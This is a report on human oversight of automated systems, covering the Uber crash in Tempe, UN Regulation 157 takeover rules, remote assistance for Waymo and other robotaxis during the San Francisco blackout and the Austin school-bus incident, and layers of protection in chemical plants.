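| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| about 6 | 44 | The operator looks down |
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Radar detects the woman; the system labels her a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | about 45 | The label switches between "other" and "vehicle" |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | The label changes to "bicycle" |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | The label is "other" again; the system plans to steer around her |
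| 1.2 | 43.2 | The label is "bicycle", now in the car's path; the system registers an emergency and withholds braking |
| about 1 | 43 | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | An alarm sounds and the system plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | The operator turns the wheel |

The system tracked her for more than five seconds without recognizing that she was crossing. Each time the software reclassified her, it discarded her previous positions and treated her as a new object. Without those positions, it predicted either that she would stay still or that she would travel along the next lane like a vehicle. It also could not assume that a pedestrian meant to cross where there was no crosswalk. Yet operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered people doing this, and Uber's training prepared them for it.

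When the software finally detected an emergency, a feature called "action suppression" withheld braking for one second while the system checked the hazard or looked for another path. Uber had added the delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. Uber relied on the operator to take over during that second if necessary, but the car did not alert the operator when the delay began.

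After the second had passed, the system would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it was designed to sound an alarm and slow the car gently, even if braking hard would have reduced the speed of impact.

### The wait and the brakes

The limits on braking mattered at least as much as the delay. Uber had capped braking at 7 metres per second squared (m/s²), roughly that of an emergency stop, and the rate at which braking could build up at 5 m/s² per second. At that rate, the brakes would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach the maximum allowed force, but the collision was 1.2 seconds away.

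The NTSB's speeds allow an estimate of what different braking would have achieved. The car was about 22 metres from the point of collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Apart from the actual speed, the following figures were calculated from those data and are not NTSB findings.

| Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact | Speed at the point of collision |
|---|---|
| What actually happened | 39 mph |
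| Uber's limits, without the one-second wait | about 35 mph |
| The same cap, with a build-up four times as fast | about 23 mph |
| The full 7 m/s² at once | about 18 mph |
| The most the tyres could achieve on that road, at once | 0 mph (stops just short) |

The figure in the second row is for braking that builds up from zero, but the car was already slowing slightly for a right turn ahead. Including that lowers the figure to about 31 miles an hour. No brake reaches full force at once, so the last two rows are best cases. Still, a faster build-up would have improved the woman's chances of survival much more than removing the wait alone, which would have cut the impact speed by only 4 to 8 miles an hour. Brian Tefft estimated in 2011, for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, that a pedestrian's average risk of death is 10 per cent at 23 miles an hour and 50 per cent at 42.

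After the crash, Uber gradually removed the delay, quadrupled the build-up limit, and let the system brake hard even when braking could only soften a collision. It reported no increase in false emergency stops. That is weak evidence that the original fear was misplaced, because by then the cars drove no faster than 25 miles an hour on a one-mile loop.

### What the operator could have done

The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. When investigators returned to the road at night with the same car and an officer dressed like the victim, the driver could see the officer from 637 feet (194 metres) away. On the night of the crash, the car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact. The NTSB calculated that a driver who braked fully within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped in time. It allowed 2 to 4 seconds in total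 for noticing and responding.

That estimate is, if anything, cautious. The NTSB allowed for the full 2.1 seconds the car would take to stop, but a braking car covers less ground in that time than one at constant speed. From 44 miles an hour, the car needed about 21 metres to stop, a distance it would have covered in 1.1 seconds without braking. Full braking could therefore have started as late as 2.8 seconds after the curve. In Zhang and colleagues' meta-analysis, drivers who had to monitor a Level 2 system took 2.14 seconds on average to take over. A typical attentive operator would have stopped in time, but a slow one might not have.

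The actual operator was not attentive. Her phone streamed a television show throughout the trip, and she looked down towards it for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving. One glance earlier in the trip, on the same stretch of road, lasted 26.5 seconds. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data showed no interaction.

The NTSB treated this as a typical result of complacency and faulted Uber for doing too little about it. The operator had driven the route 73 times in automated mode, and Uber's cars had completed it about 50,000 times. Each car originally carried two people, one to watch the road and one to log events, but about five months before the crash Uber gave both jobs to one person so it could run more cars. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. When they did, usually after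 a report of misconduct, they found violations. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators using their phones, dismissed nine and retrained the rest.

An attentive operator could probably have prevented the crash in 2.8 seconds, but Uber had no good reason to expect the operator to be attentive at that moment, after months of watching a car drive itself. A safety case that relies on takeover needs evidence that a person can react in time and that they will still be paying attention after months of monitoring.

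### Brakes that do not ask

The Volvo came from the factory with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which brakes without anyone's approval when a collision is imminent. Both switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because Volvo's and Uber's radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Uber solved both problems after the crash.

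Volvo simulated what its system would have done, using 20 variations of the woman's speed and angle. The warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, and the brakes would have come on 1.4 seconds before. In 17 variations the car avoided her because slowing down gave her time to walk clear, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 miles an hour. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed the sensors worked perfectly. But Thatcham Research, a British test centre, repeated the scene on a closed track with a dummy and a standard car of the same model, which either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

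Evidence from ordinary traffic also favours automatic braking. In a 2017 study, Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by insurers, compared the crash records of cars with and without collision warnings and automatic braking. A warning alone, which leaves the braking to the driver, reduced crashes into the car in front by 27 per cent. Adding automatic braking, which acts when the driver does not, raised the reduction to 50 per cent. People who pay extra for safety equipment may drive more carefully, but that applies to buyers of either system, so it cannot easily explain the difference between the two results.

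Pedestrians benefit less. In a 2022 study, Cicchino found that braking systems able to detect pedestrians reduced crashes with them by about 27 per cent, but she found no benefit on unlit roads at night. The road in Tempe had street lighting, so this doesn't contradict Volvo's simulation, but it is a reason not to assume that sensors work perfectly.

Uber's fear of false alarms also had some basis. In early 2022 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation into about 416,000 Teslas after drivers sent 354 complaints of sudden braking for no apparent reason. Even justified braking can cause a rear-end crash. In Cicchino's 2017 study, cars with both warning and automatic braking were 20 per cent more likely to be hit from behind, perhaps because they stopped more abruptly than the drivers behind them expected.

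Designers make emergency braking, like the F-16's collision avoidance system, act only at the last moment, when a false alarm is unlikely and the driver has already had a chance to act. Uber's system also held back to avoid false alarms, but it continued to do so after the danger had become real.

### Ten seconds and a fallback

UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2020, sets rules for conditional automation that keeps a car in its lane. It originally allowed speeds of up to 60 kilometres an hour, and since January 2023 it has allowed up to 130.

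When the system reaches its limits, it must issue a "transition demand", the regulation's term for a takeover request, and keep driving in the meantime. The demand must become more insistent within four seconds. If the driver does not take over, the car starts a "minimum risk manoeuvre", in which it slows down, normally in its own lane, and stops with its hazard lights on. The manoeuvre may not begin until ten seconds after the demand, unless the car or the system has a severe fault. For events the system can foresee, such as the end of a motorway, it must issue the demand early enough for the car to stop beforehand if the driver does not respond.

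When a collision is about to happen, the regulation requires the system to brake or swerve without waiting for the driver. It leaves only the slower handovers to the driver, whereas Uber relied on its operator to handle an emergency with a second left.

Ten seconds is well above the average takeover time of 2.72 seconds and above the seven seconds common in experiments. It is well below the 25.7 seconds that one unhurried driver took in Eriksson and Stanton's study, but under the regulation the car stops rather than crashes if the driver is too slow. A car standing in a motorway lane is still dangerous, because it is an obstacle for everyone behind it. Stopping is safer than driving on blindly, but it would be a poor routine response to drivers who do not take over.

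The first conditional systems on the market worked only under narrow conditions. Honda leased 100 cars with such a system in Japan in 2021. Mercedes-Benz began selling its version, Drive Pilot, in Germany in 2022, for dense motorway traffic at up to 60 kilometres an hour, and German authorities approved it for up to 95 in late 2024. Low speed makes the handover easier because the sensors don't have to detect obstacles from as far away. To give the driver ten seconds' warning, they must detect an obstacle 167 metres ahead at 60 kilometres an hour and 361 metres ahead at 130.

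### Checking that the driver is available

A driver who has fallen asleep can't respond to a takeover request, so Regulation 157 requires the car to check that the driver is in the seat, wearing the belt and available to respond. At least two separate signs, such as blinking, head movement or use of the car's controls, must have confirmed this within the last 30 seconds. If they have not, the car gives a warning and issues a transition demand within 15 more seconds.

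Driver assistance requires stricter monitoring because the driver is supposed to be watching the road. EU rules require new cars to warn a driver who looks down for too long, which means about three and a half seconds at speeds above 50 kilometres an hour. The requirement took effect for new models in July 2024 and for all new cars in July 2026.

In Tempe, such a warning would have sounded about 2.5 seconds before impact. To stop the car in time, full braking had to begin at least about 1.1 seconds before impact, so the operator would have had about 1.4 seconds to look up, recognise the woman and brake. Some drivers can react that quickly, but the average driver takes longer. The warning would probably have helped more earlier in the trip, when the operator's 26.5-second glance would have set it off and a supervisor could have acted on it. Uber later installed a similar system, in which a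 camera sounds a chime when the operator has looked away for several seconds and a supervisor reviews the recording.

A camera can measure where a driver is looking but not whether the driver understands what is happening on the road. Someone can stare ahead while thinking about something else, or learn to avoid alerts by glancing up every few seconds. Many systems do not even monitor the driver's gaze adequately. In 2024, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety rated the safeguards of 11 out of 14 driver assistance systems poor, only one acceptable, and none good.

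### Who takes the blame

The NTSB judged that the Tempe crash happened because the operator was distracted by her phone and failed to watch the road. It listed as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment, its weak supervision of operators, its failure to deal with complacency, the pedestrian's crossing while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's lax oversight. The NTSB does not assign legal liability. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for criminal charges against Uber. In 2020 a grand jury indicted the operator for negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

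The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this pattern a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that a person with limited control over an automated system similarly absorbs the blame when it fails, which protects the technology and the company behind it. She developed the idea from older cases, including the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, where accounts of human error drew attention away from the design of the systems people had to operate.

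The term fits Tempe only in part. The operator had far more control than it implies. Her job was to watch the road, and she could have stopped the car by pressing the brake. Nobody had designed the system to make that impossible. But her attention was only one of several things that could have saved the woman's life. If Uber had left Volvo's braking system on, the crash would probably not have been fatal, even with the operator looking at her phone. Engineers and managers had time to think about that choice, but only the operator, who had seconds to act, faced a criminal charge.

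Blaming the operator also does little to prevent the next crash. The threat of prosecution may persuade some operators to put their phones away, but complacency also affects those who are trying to pay attention. A company that knows the operator will be blamed has less reason to pay for a second operator or to review the recordings.

Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person in the driver's seat cannot be prosecuted for the way the car drives while an authorised system is driving. This immunity ends when the person takes over, or when the transition period after a request to take over runs out. A shorter transition period gives the driver less time to act, but it also makes a slow driver legally responsible for the car sooner, which gives manufacturers a reason to prefer it.

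## What happens when a driverless car asks a remote person before it moves?

When a driverless taxi's software cannot tell what to do, it contacts a person in an office, sometimes on another continent. The industry calls this remote assistance. It is a form of escalation, because the car refers only uncertain situations to people. The person usually has more time than a driver who must take over in an emergency, since the car can stop while it waits. But a stopped car may block a lane, and Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has about 70 people on duty for some 3,000 cars.

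### From question to answer

In February 2026 the US senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how their remote assistance works. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, replied in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026). Motional, Waymo, Tesla and others also sent letters.

Motional's letter describes a typical request. A robotaxi meets unusual traffic controls in a drop-off area, stops and contacts an agent, who can see through its outside cameras. The car also sends a plan for getting past. The agent approves the plan or suggests another, such as two lane changes to get around a blockage. The car checks its surroundings again before moving and stays put if something is in the way. If the agent cannot solve the problem, Motional may send someone to the car.

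Waymo's cars do not always wait for an answer when they ask a remote agent for advice. According to Waymo's letter, a car may ask even when its software is confident enough to proceed, and it usually resolves the question itself before anyone answers. The questions range from whether the cabin is clean to how to drive around an obstacle. An agent spends a few seconds on a request, then returns to a shared pool to take one from another car. Many of these requests are not approval gates, because a request works as one only when the car stays still until the answer comes.

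All seven companies told Markey that their software would ignore dangerous advice. Waymo gives the example of a car that waited to take a suggested route because a cyclist was about to ride into its path. The software can reject the person's answer, whereas the person has the final say at an ordinary approval gate.

In remote driving, by contrast, a person steers, brakes and accelerates through a data link, so any delay on the link affects how the car moves. According to research Markey's staff cite, even a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous. A car going 30 miles an hour covers four metres in that time. The same delay hardly matters when a stationary car is waiting for a yes or no.

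Aurora designed its trucks so that nobody, including an attacker, can drive them remotely. Tesla allows remote driving as a last resort. Its operators can take control only when the car is stopped or nearly stopped, and can then drive it at up to 10 miles an hour. Waymo has a tool that lets an agent move a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 miles an hour, but as of February 2026 it had used the tool only in training.

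### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

On a Saturday shortly before Christmas, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to roughly 30 per cent of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns, but the cars sometimes also asked a remote agent to confirm that they could go. *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post Waymo published after the outage, explains that the company introduced these confirmations out of caution when its service was new.

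The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But so many sent confirmation requests at about the same time that a backlog formed, and some cars waited in streets that were already congested. Waymo suspended its service, instructed its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves.

City supervisors held a hearing about the failure on 2 March 2026. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, more than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at dark intersections or in traffic lanes. That is half the fleet Waymo reported two months later across six cities, so the figure may count stoppages rather than separate cars. People had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases, and first responders removed at least two. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had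 caused the outage.

City staff also struggled to reach the company, and in one case waited almost an hour for a response. Waymo apologised at the hearing and said the surge of requests from its cars had slowed its responses, including those on its hotline for first responders. It declined to say how long the cars had blocked traffic, how many cars each remote agent served, or when it would have more capacity.

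Waymo's main remedy was to make its cars ask for confirmation less often. A software update gives them information about local power cuts so that they can cross dark intersections more decisively. The company also told the supervisors that it had trained its hotline staff further and now ranks problems by urgency. With the update, people set a rule for power cuts in advance instead of confirming each crossing. This removes a delay, but it also removes the agents' chance to catch errors before a car crosses. Waymo has not published how often an agent told a car not to cross.

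### When requests arrive faster than answers

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty worldwide and a fleet of 3,000 cars. Assuming each request takes an agent 30 seconds, the 70 agents can handle 140 requests a minute, which allows each car one request about every 21 minutes.

If the cars send requests more often than that, the line grows for as long as the excess lasts. At 200 requests a minute, it grows by 60 a minute. After half an hour, 1,800 requests are waiting, and a new one has to wait 13 minutes. If demand then falls to 100 a minute, the agents need another 45 minutes to clear the line.

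A large pool of agents copes well with chance variation as long as average demand stays below capacity. Suppose requests arrive at random and take varying times to handle, with an average of 30 seconds. According to the standard queueing formula, if a single agent is busy 95 per cent of the time, cars wait nine and a half minutes on average. If 70 equally busy agents share one line, the average wait is about five seconds, because one of them is nearly always about to finish.

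That advantage depends on the cars asking for unrelated reasons. If each of the 3,000 cars asks once an hour, the agents receive an average of 50 requests a minute, and chance alone will rarely push this above 70 a minute. About 25 agents are busy at any moment. From these averages, a manager might conclude that the company needs far fewer than 70 agents.

Then the power fails in one city, and 600 cars there each reach a dark signal after every two minutes of driving. If they all ask for confirmation, they send 300 requests a minute, while the other 2,400 cars still send 40. Demand is now almost two and a half times capacity. The line eventually stops growing, because a car that is already waiting does not send another request. The agents have time for about 100 of the city's requests a minute, so each of the 600 cars gets an answer every six minutes. It drives for two of them and waits for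 four, so about 400 cars are standing still at any moment. Cars in cities that still have power also wait four minutes for an answer.

Serving 340 requests a minute without a backlog would take at least 170 agents, most of whom would have nothing to do on a normal day. Fewer agents are needed if one person confirms that a district has no power and that answer is applied to every car there, although a mistake would then also affect every car. The company can also take cars off the road as soon as the queue of requests starts to grow, which works better before they are stuck in traffic.

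These invented figures show how a backlog can form, but they do not fully explain the one in San Francisco. Even if all 7,000 crossings had needed confirmation within six hours, the agents would have received only about 19 requests a minute, a seventh of the assumed capacity. Perhaps the requests were concentrated in much shorter periods, or took far longer than 30 seconds. Police were directing traffic by hand at some intersections, and it takes longer to work out whom an officer is waving through than to confirm that a light is off. Waymo also certifies agents for particular tasks, so not every agent can take every request. Waymo has not published its detailed records of request rates, which would show how much each of these factors mattered.

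### Austin, 12 January 2026

Three weeks after the blackout, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, received an answer quickly enough, but it was wrong. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report, reconstructs the incident from video. At about 7:55 on a clear morning, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms, the hinged stop signs on its side, were out. Texas law required drivers in both directions to stop.

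The empty Waymo car approached from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop. Three other cars then passed the bus. The Waymo car sent a remote agent in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car went by, and the agent answered "No". The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed. Nobody was hurt.

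In this case the car had stopped correctly, and the remote person's mistake sent it on. The usual worry about an approval gate is the opposite, that the person will approve the model's mistake. It is unclear whether the car would have stayed stopped without an answer, because Waymo had recently recalled these cars for a defect that could make them pass a school bus after first stopping for it.

The car's ability to reject bad advice did not help. That ability works best against dangers the software can detect by itself, such as a cyclist in the suggested path. If the software requested help because it could not detect whether the bus's signals were on, it had little basis for rejecting the agent's answer. The lane ahead may well have looked clear, and four other cars had just passed the bus in other lanes.

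The NTSB has not yet determined the cause. The agent may have misread the image, or the camera view may have been poor. Markey's staff suggest that the agent may have lacked a US driving licence or seen an outdated picture because of a slow connection, but neither explanation fits well. The agent was in Michigan, and Waymo's agents without US licences work abroad. Waymo puts the typical one-way delay from its US offices at about 150 milliseconds, and a picture that old would still have shown the stop arms.

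Waiting would also have done little harm, because the taxi was empty and a school bus drives on once the students are aboard. Waymo could require a second agent to agree before a car passes a possible school bus. That would catch one agent's mistake, but an unclear picture could mislead both, and each such question would take twice as much of the agents' time.

### The investigations since then

Waymo had supposedly corrected its cars' behaviour around school buses before the Austin incident. NHTSA had opened an investigation in October 2025, and Waymo finished updating its software on 17 November and formally recalled 3,067 vehicles in December. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that the Austin school district had counted 23 illegal passes by late January, including some after the recall. The district had asked Waymo to stop operating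 while school buses were running, but the company refused, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*.

Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, replied that none of the incidents had involved a collision and that Waymo's cars behaved better around school buses than human drivers. He pointed out that human drivers in Austin had committed more than 10,000 such violations a year. Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus on East Oltorf Street were ordinary passenger cars, presumably with human drivers. But there are far more human drivers than Waymo cars, so a fair comparison would need to account for how many school buses each group encountered.

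The NTSB opened its own investigation on 23 January 2026 and expected it to take 12 to 14 months, so its final report is due in early 2027. Lung and Carlson (2026) explain in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* that the agency can recommend changes but cannot enforce them.

NHTSA can demand a further recall. In November 2026 it opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles to examine whether the first recall had worked. Most of the incidents it had identified took place after Waymo reported the update complete, according to *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters story in Claims Journal. Opening a query does not mean that NHTSA has found the update failed. Waymo responded that it had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*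 (2026).

NHTSA treats the total number of incidents as confidential, according to *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a Bot Mutiny blog post about the filing. The published counts also do not separate cases where an agent gave a wrong answer from cases where the software acted alone. The two need different fixes, because a better bus detector does not correct an agent's wrong answer unless the car also gives its own detection priority over that answer.

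### What the companies told Senator Markey

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, published by Senator Edward J. Markey's office in March 2026, criticises seven driverless car companies for secrecy and for the lack of common standards. All seven refused to disclose how often their cars ask for help.

Waymo argued that the number of requests is a poor measure of how well its cars drive, because the software resolves most of them before an agent replies. It added that requests per mile had fallen. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, considered such figures confidential and impossible to compare between companies. Motional said that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 per cent of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6 per cent. These are shares of the total, so they do not show whether the cars ask less often.

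Markey wants the request rates because they would show how autonomous the cars are. Waymo has a point that a car asking for help it doesn't need isn't necessarily a worse driver. But cities still need the rates because, together with the average time per request and the number of agents, they show how large a surge in requests the company can handle before its cars start blocking streets.

Most of the companies were more open about latency, the time a signal takes to travel between car and agent:

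| Company | Typical one-way delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Waymo, US agents | 150 ms | – |
| Waymo, agents abroad | 250 ms | – |
| Nuro | 200 ms | – |
| Motional | 300 ms to the agent, 80 ms back | – |
| Zoox | – | 333 ms |
| Aurora and Tesla | – | – |

(A dash means that Markey's staff published no figure.)

Markey's staff regard these differences as a serious risk because danger can arise within tenths of a second, but this is one of their weaker arguments. Waymo does not rely on its agents to avoid collisions, and an agent needs seconds to look at a scene and answer, so another 100 milliseconds changes little. The criticism applies better to Tesla's remote driving, but Tesla gave no latency figures. For remote assistance, the total time from the car's request to the agent's answer, including the wait for a free agent, is a more useful measure.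 Waymo says this averages "a matter of seconds", but an average over many quiet days doesn't show how long cars waited on a day like 20 December.

About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines and need a local driving licence, not a US one. The other companies employ agents only in the United States and require US licences, except for a few Motional agents who cannot get one because of a disability. Knowledge of local traffic law probably matters for some questions, such as when to stop for a school bus, and much less for others, such as whether a passenger has left a bag behind. Waymo reserves more complex work, including collisions and contact with the police, for a team in the United States.

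Aurora's agents work 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility's work less than eight hours, with a ten-minute break after every 75 minutes. A tired agent can misread a picture, although findings on fading attention do not apply directly, because answering occasional requests is less monotonous than watching a car drive itself. May Mobility reviews past sessions for mistakes, and Tesla audits a random selection, but neither company told Markey what share of answers were wrong. Without that figure, outsiders cannot estimate whether asking the agent makes a car safer.

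### California's deadlines

California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) summarises the new rules for driverless vehicles that California adopted on 28 April 2026. Companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds. Emergency officials can also declare an area off limits, and companies then have two minutes to direct their cars to leave it. The emergency response provisions took effect on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert.

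The 30-second limit applies to calls from emergency officials, not to requests from the cars. A company could meet it with a separate team of telephone staff while hundreds of cars still waited for remote agents. Separate teams make sense because a disaster increases both kinds of demand at once. But even after someone answers the official's call, the car still has to move, and a car stuck in a traffic jam cannot leave a closed area in two minutes, whatever instruction it receives.

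The rules also require companies to report when their vehicles become immobilised, which should eventually reveal some of what Waymo would not tell the San Francisco supervisors. Remote staff must meet licensing and training requirements. If a company's cars prove unsafe, the state can limit how many it operates, where, and in what weather. Limiting the number of cars could keep the fleet small enough for its remote agents to handle, but the state would need to know the request rates to choose the right number.

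### When a stopped car is in the way

Companies usually treat stopping as the safe state. According to Interiano, an Aurora truck that gets no reply makes a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. Motional's cars move to a safe position or stop if they lose their connection. Stopping works well for one car on a quiet street, because a stopped car cannot run anyone over and other cars can drive around it.

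The San Francisco cars were also stationary, and they delayed an ambulance. Stopping prevented collisions the cars might have caused, but it harmed people elsewhere in the city, and that harm increased with the number of cars and the length of the wait. A designer who considers only the risk to people near the car will make it wait too long.

The cost rule for human checks can account for this harm by counting delays to others in the cost of a review. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a confirmation at a dark traffic signal prevents one crash in every 100,000 crossings, and a crash costs $200,000. Each confirmation is worth $2. If a standing car costs the people behind it $1 a minute, the answer is worth waiting for only if it comes within two minutes. The car could therefore have a time limit, after which it crosses under the four-way stop rule already in its software. A single ambulance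 in the queue would make waiting far more expensive. Crossing without an answer would also be riskier where a police officer is directing traffic, because the four-way stop rule no longer applies there.

The same time limit would be dangerous beside a school bus, because a child may be crossing in front of the bus, out of view of the car's cameras. Waiting there does little harm, so if no answer arrives, the car should stay until the bus has pulled in its stop arms. Each kind of question therefore needs its own default for when no one answers.

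Pulling over is often better than waiting in the lane or driving on, but it requires free space at the roadside, and some cars need a person's help to get there. After a Waymo car struck a child in Santa Monica in January 2026, causing minor injuries, it stopped in the traffic lane. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reported that a remote agent called the emergency number and later directed the car to the kerb. During a blackout, a car blocking a lane may have to wait for that instruction behind hundreds of routine questions unless the company prioritizes it.

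Remote driving could clear some blocked lanes without sending anyone to the scene, which is Tesla's reason for allowing it. But it occupies an agent for minutes instead of seconds. If moving each of 1,500 stalled cars took three minutes, 70 agents would need more than an hour, even with no other requests to answer. Remote driving might also let an intruder move the cars. A company with a large fleet in one city would do better to have the cars park themselves before the streets fill up.

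## How do plants and data centres divide decisions between models and operators?

A driverless car waiting for a remote agent often has nothing else ready to act in the agent's place. Designers of chemical plants and refineries assume that the controller will sometimes fail and that the operator will sometimes miss the failure, so they add further protections behind both. Machine-learning models now handle some of the control in plants and data centres, and the harm a wrong output can do there depends on which of those protections still work when the model is wrong.

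### Four layers around a tank

Suppose a pipe fills a tank with a flammable solvent. A sensor measures the level, and a controller opens or closes the inlet valve to keep the level near a target, called the set point. The controller is usually a small computer that follows a fixed formula, and it makes these corrections all day without an operator's approval.

If the level keeps rising, an alarm sounds in the control room and an operator stops the pump. If the operator does nothing, an interlock with its own level sensor and shut-off valve closes that valve at a fixed level, whatever the controller is doing. Physical protection comes last. A wall around the tank holds any solvent that overflows, and on a closed vessel a relief valve opens under pressure, without a computer or electricity.

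A driver who supervises driver assistance may be the last protection before a crash, but a plant operator has other layers of protection behind them. If the operator falls asleep, the interlock still closes the valve.

Yokogawa (2022), a Japanese maker of control systems, distinguishes three jobs a model can do in such a plant:

| The model's job | Example with the tank | If the output is wrong and nobody reacts |
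|---|---|---|
| Suggests set points to the operator | "Hold the level at 70 per cent" | Nothing changes |
| Enters set points itself | Changes the target to 70 per cent, within a permitted range of 40 to 80 | The old controller holds the wrong level, but inside the range |
| Sets the valve directly | Opens the inlet valve to 35 per cent | The level may rise until the interlock closes the shut-off valve |

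When a model enters set points, the ordinary controller stays in place, and engineers can limit the range of set points the model can choose. If the model sets the valve itself, it replaces the controller, so its mistakes reach the process directly.

### What an operator's response is worth

Engineers estimate how often all the layers will fail together with a method called layer-of-protection analysis. They take the frequency of the original fault and multiply it by the probability that each layer fails when the plant needs it:

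accident frequency = fault frequency × P(operator fails) × P(interlock fails)

Suppose the tank's level control fails once every ten years on average, and each failure would cause an overflow if nothing stopped it. The operator fails to respond correctly to one alarm in ten, and the interlock fails one time in 100. Overflows would then occur at a rate of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 a year, or one every 10,000 years. Removing the operator would raise the rate to one every 1,000 years, and removing only the interlock would raise it to one every 100 years.

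Analysts commonly follow a convention that an operator fails to respond correctly to an alarm one time in ten, so they credit the response with reducing risk at most tenfold, however skilled the operator is. They can credit a well-tested interlock with a hundredfold reduction or more. The operator's response counts only if the alarm doesn't depend on the equipment that failed, the correct response is written down, and the operator has time to carry it out. Companies commonly require at least ten minutes, and some require 20 or 30.

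Responding correctly nine times in ten is far better than the radiologists managed when they saw wrong suggestions, but the task is easier because an alarm signals that something is wrong and a written procedure gives the response. If a model picks a bad set point and no alarm sounds, the operator has to find the error unaided, as the radiologists did, and an analyst would give no credit for that check.

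A model can also weaken this layer without making an obvious mistake. Suppose the tank holds 100 cubic metres, the alarm sounds at 90, and solvent flows in at 20 cubic metres an hour. The operator has half an hour before the tank overflows. If a model triples the flow to raise production, the operator has ten minutes, which many companies would consider too short to count as protection. If control failures under the model happened once a year instead of once every ten years, overflows would become ten times as frequent, even if the operator and the interlock worked as well as before.

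### When every layer reads the same sensor

Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the layers fail independently. Suppose two of every ten control failures happen because the level sensor sticks at a low reading. A model that relies on this sensor keeps filling the tank. If the alarm uses the same sensor, it stays silent. The operator's layer gives no protection against these failures either, because an operator who checks the screen sees a normal level and has no reason to act.

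The other failures then contribute 0.08 × 0.1 × 0.01 overflows a year and the sensor failures contribute 0.02 × 1 × 0.01, for a total of 0.00028 a year. If the interlock also reads that sensor, the wall around the tank is the only remaining protection against a fire when the sensor sticks.

| Arrangement | Overflows per year | About one in |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm and interlock each have their own sensor | 0.0001 | 10,000 years |
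| Alarm shares the model's sensor | 0.00028 | 3,600 years |
| Alarm and interlock both share it | 0.02008 | 50 years |

The equipment in the last row could be identical to that in the first, except for two missing sensors. A second sensor that works on a different principle would help, as would walking to the tank to read a gauge. Adding a second operator would hardly help, because both operators would see the same wrong number. Similarly, a person who approves a model's outputs needs some evidence other than the data the model used.

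### Milford Haven, 24 July 1994

Operators at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, had to deal with a false reading and a flood of alarms at once. Lightning had started a fire in one part of the refinery and upset several other units. A valve that should have drained one vessel stayed shut, but the control system showed it as open. Liquid hydrocarbons kept flowing into the vessel and could not get out.

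The relief valves opened, which protected the vessel but sent the liquid towards the flare that burns off waste gas. The liquid filled a drum that could not empty fast enough. A pipe leading from the drum broke, and about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded about five hours after the first upset. The explosion injured 26 people, none of them seriously.

In the last 11 minutes, the two operators received 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. Nobody can read a warning, work out its cause and respond that quickly. *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a case summary by HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, lists other faults that made the alarms harder to interpret. The screens gave no overview of the process, so the operators could not easily see that more liquid was entering the vessel than leaving it. Staff also tried to keep the unit running when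 they should have shut it down, and the company had modified the plant without assessing the consequences.

The operators at Milford Haven had hours to respond, far more than the minimum response time in a layer-of-protection analysis, but the alarms did not help them use that time. A designer who looked at each alarm separately could have credited the operators with responding to all 275. The Institution of Chemical Engineers' *Milford Haven incident summary 24 Jul 94* recommends documenting the operator's response to each alarm and limiting the total number to what one operator can monitor. It also recommends that a critically high level in a flare drum should promptly trigger the removal of liquid.

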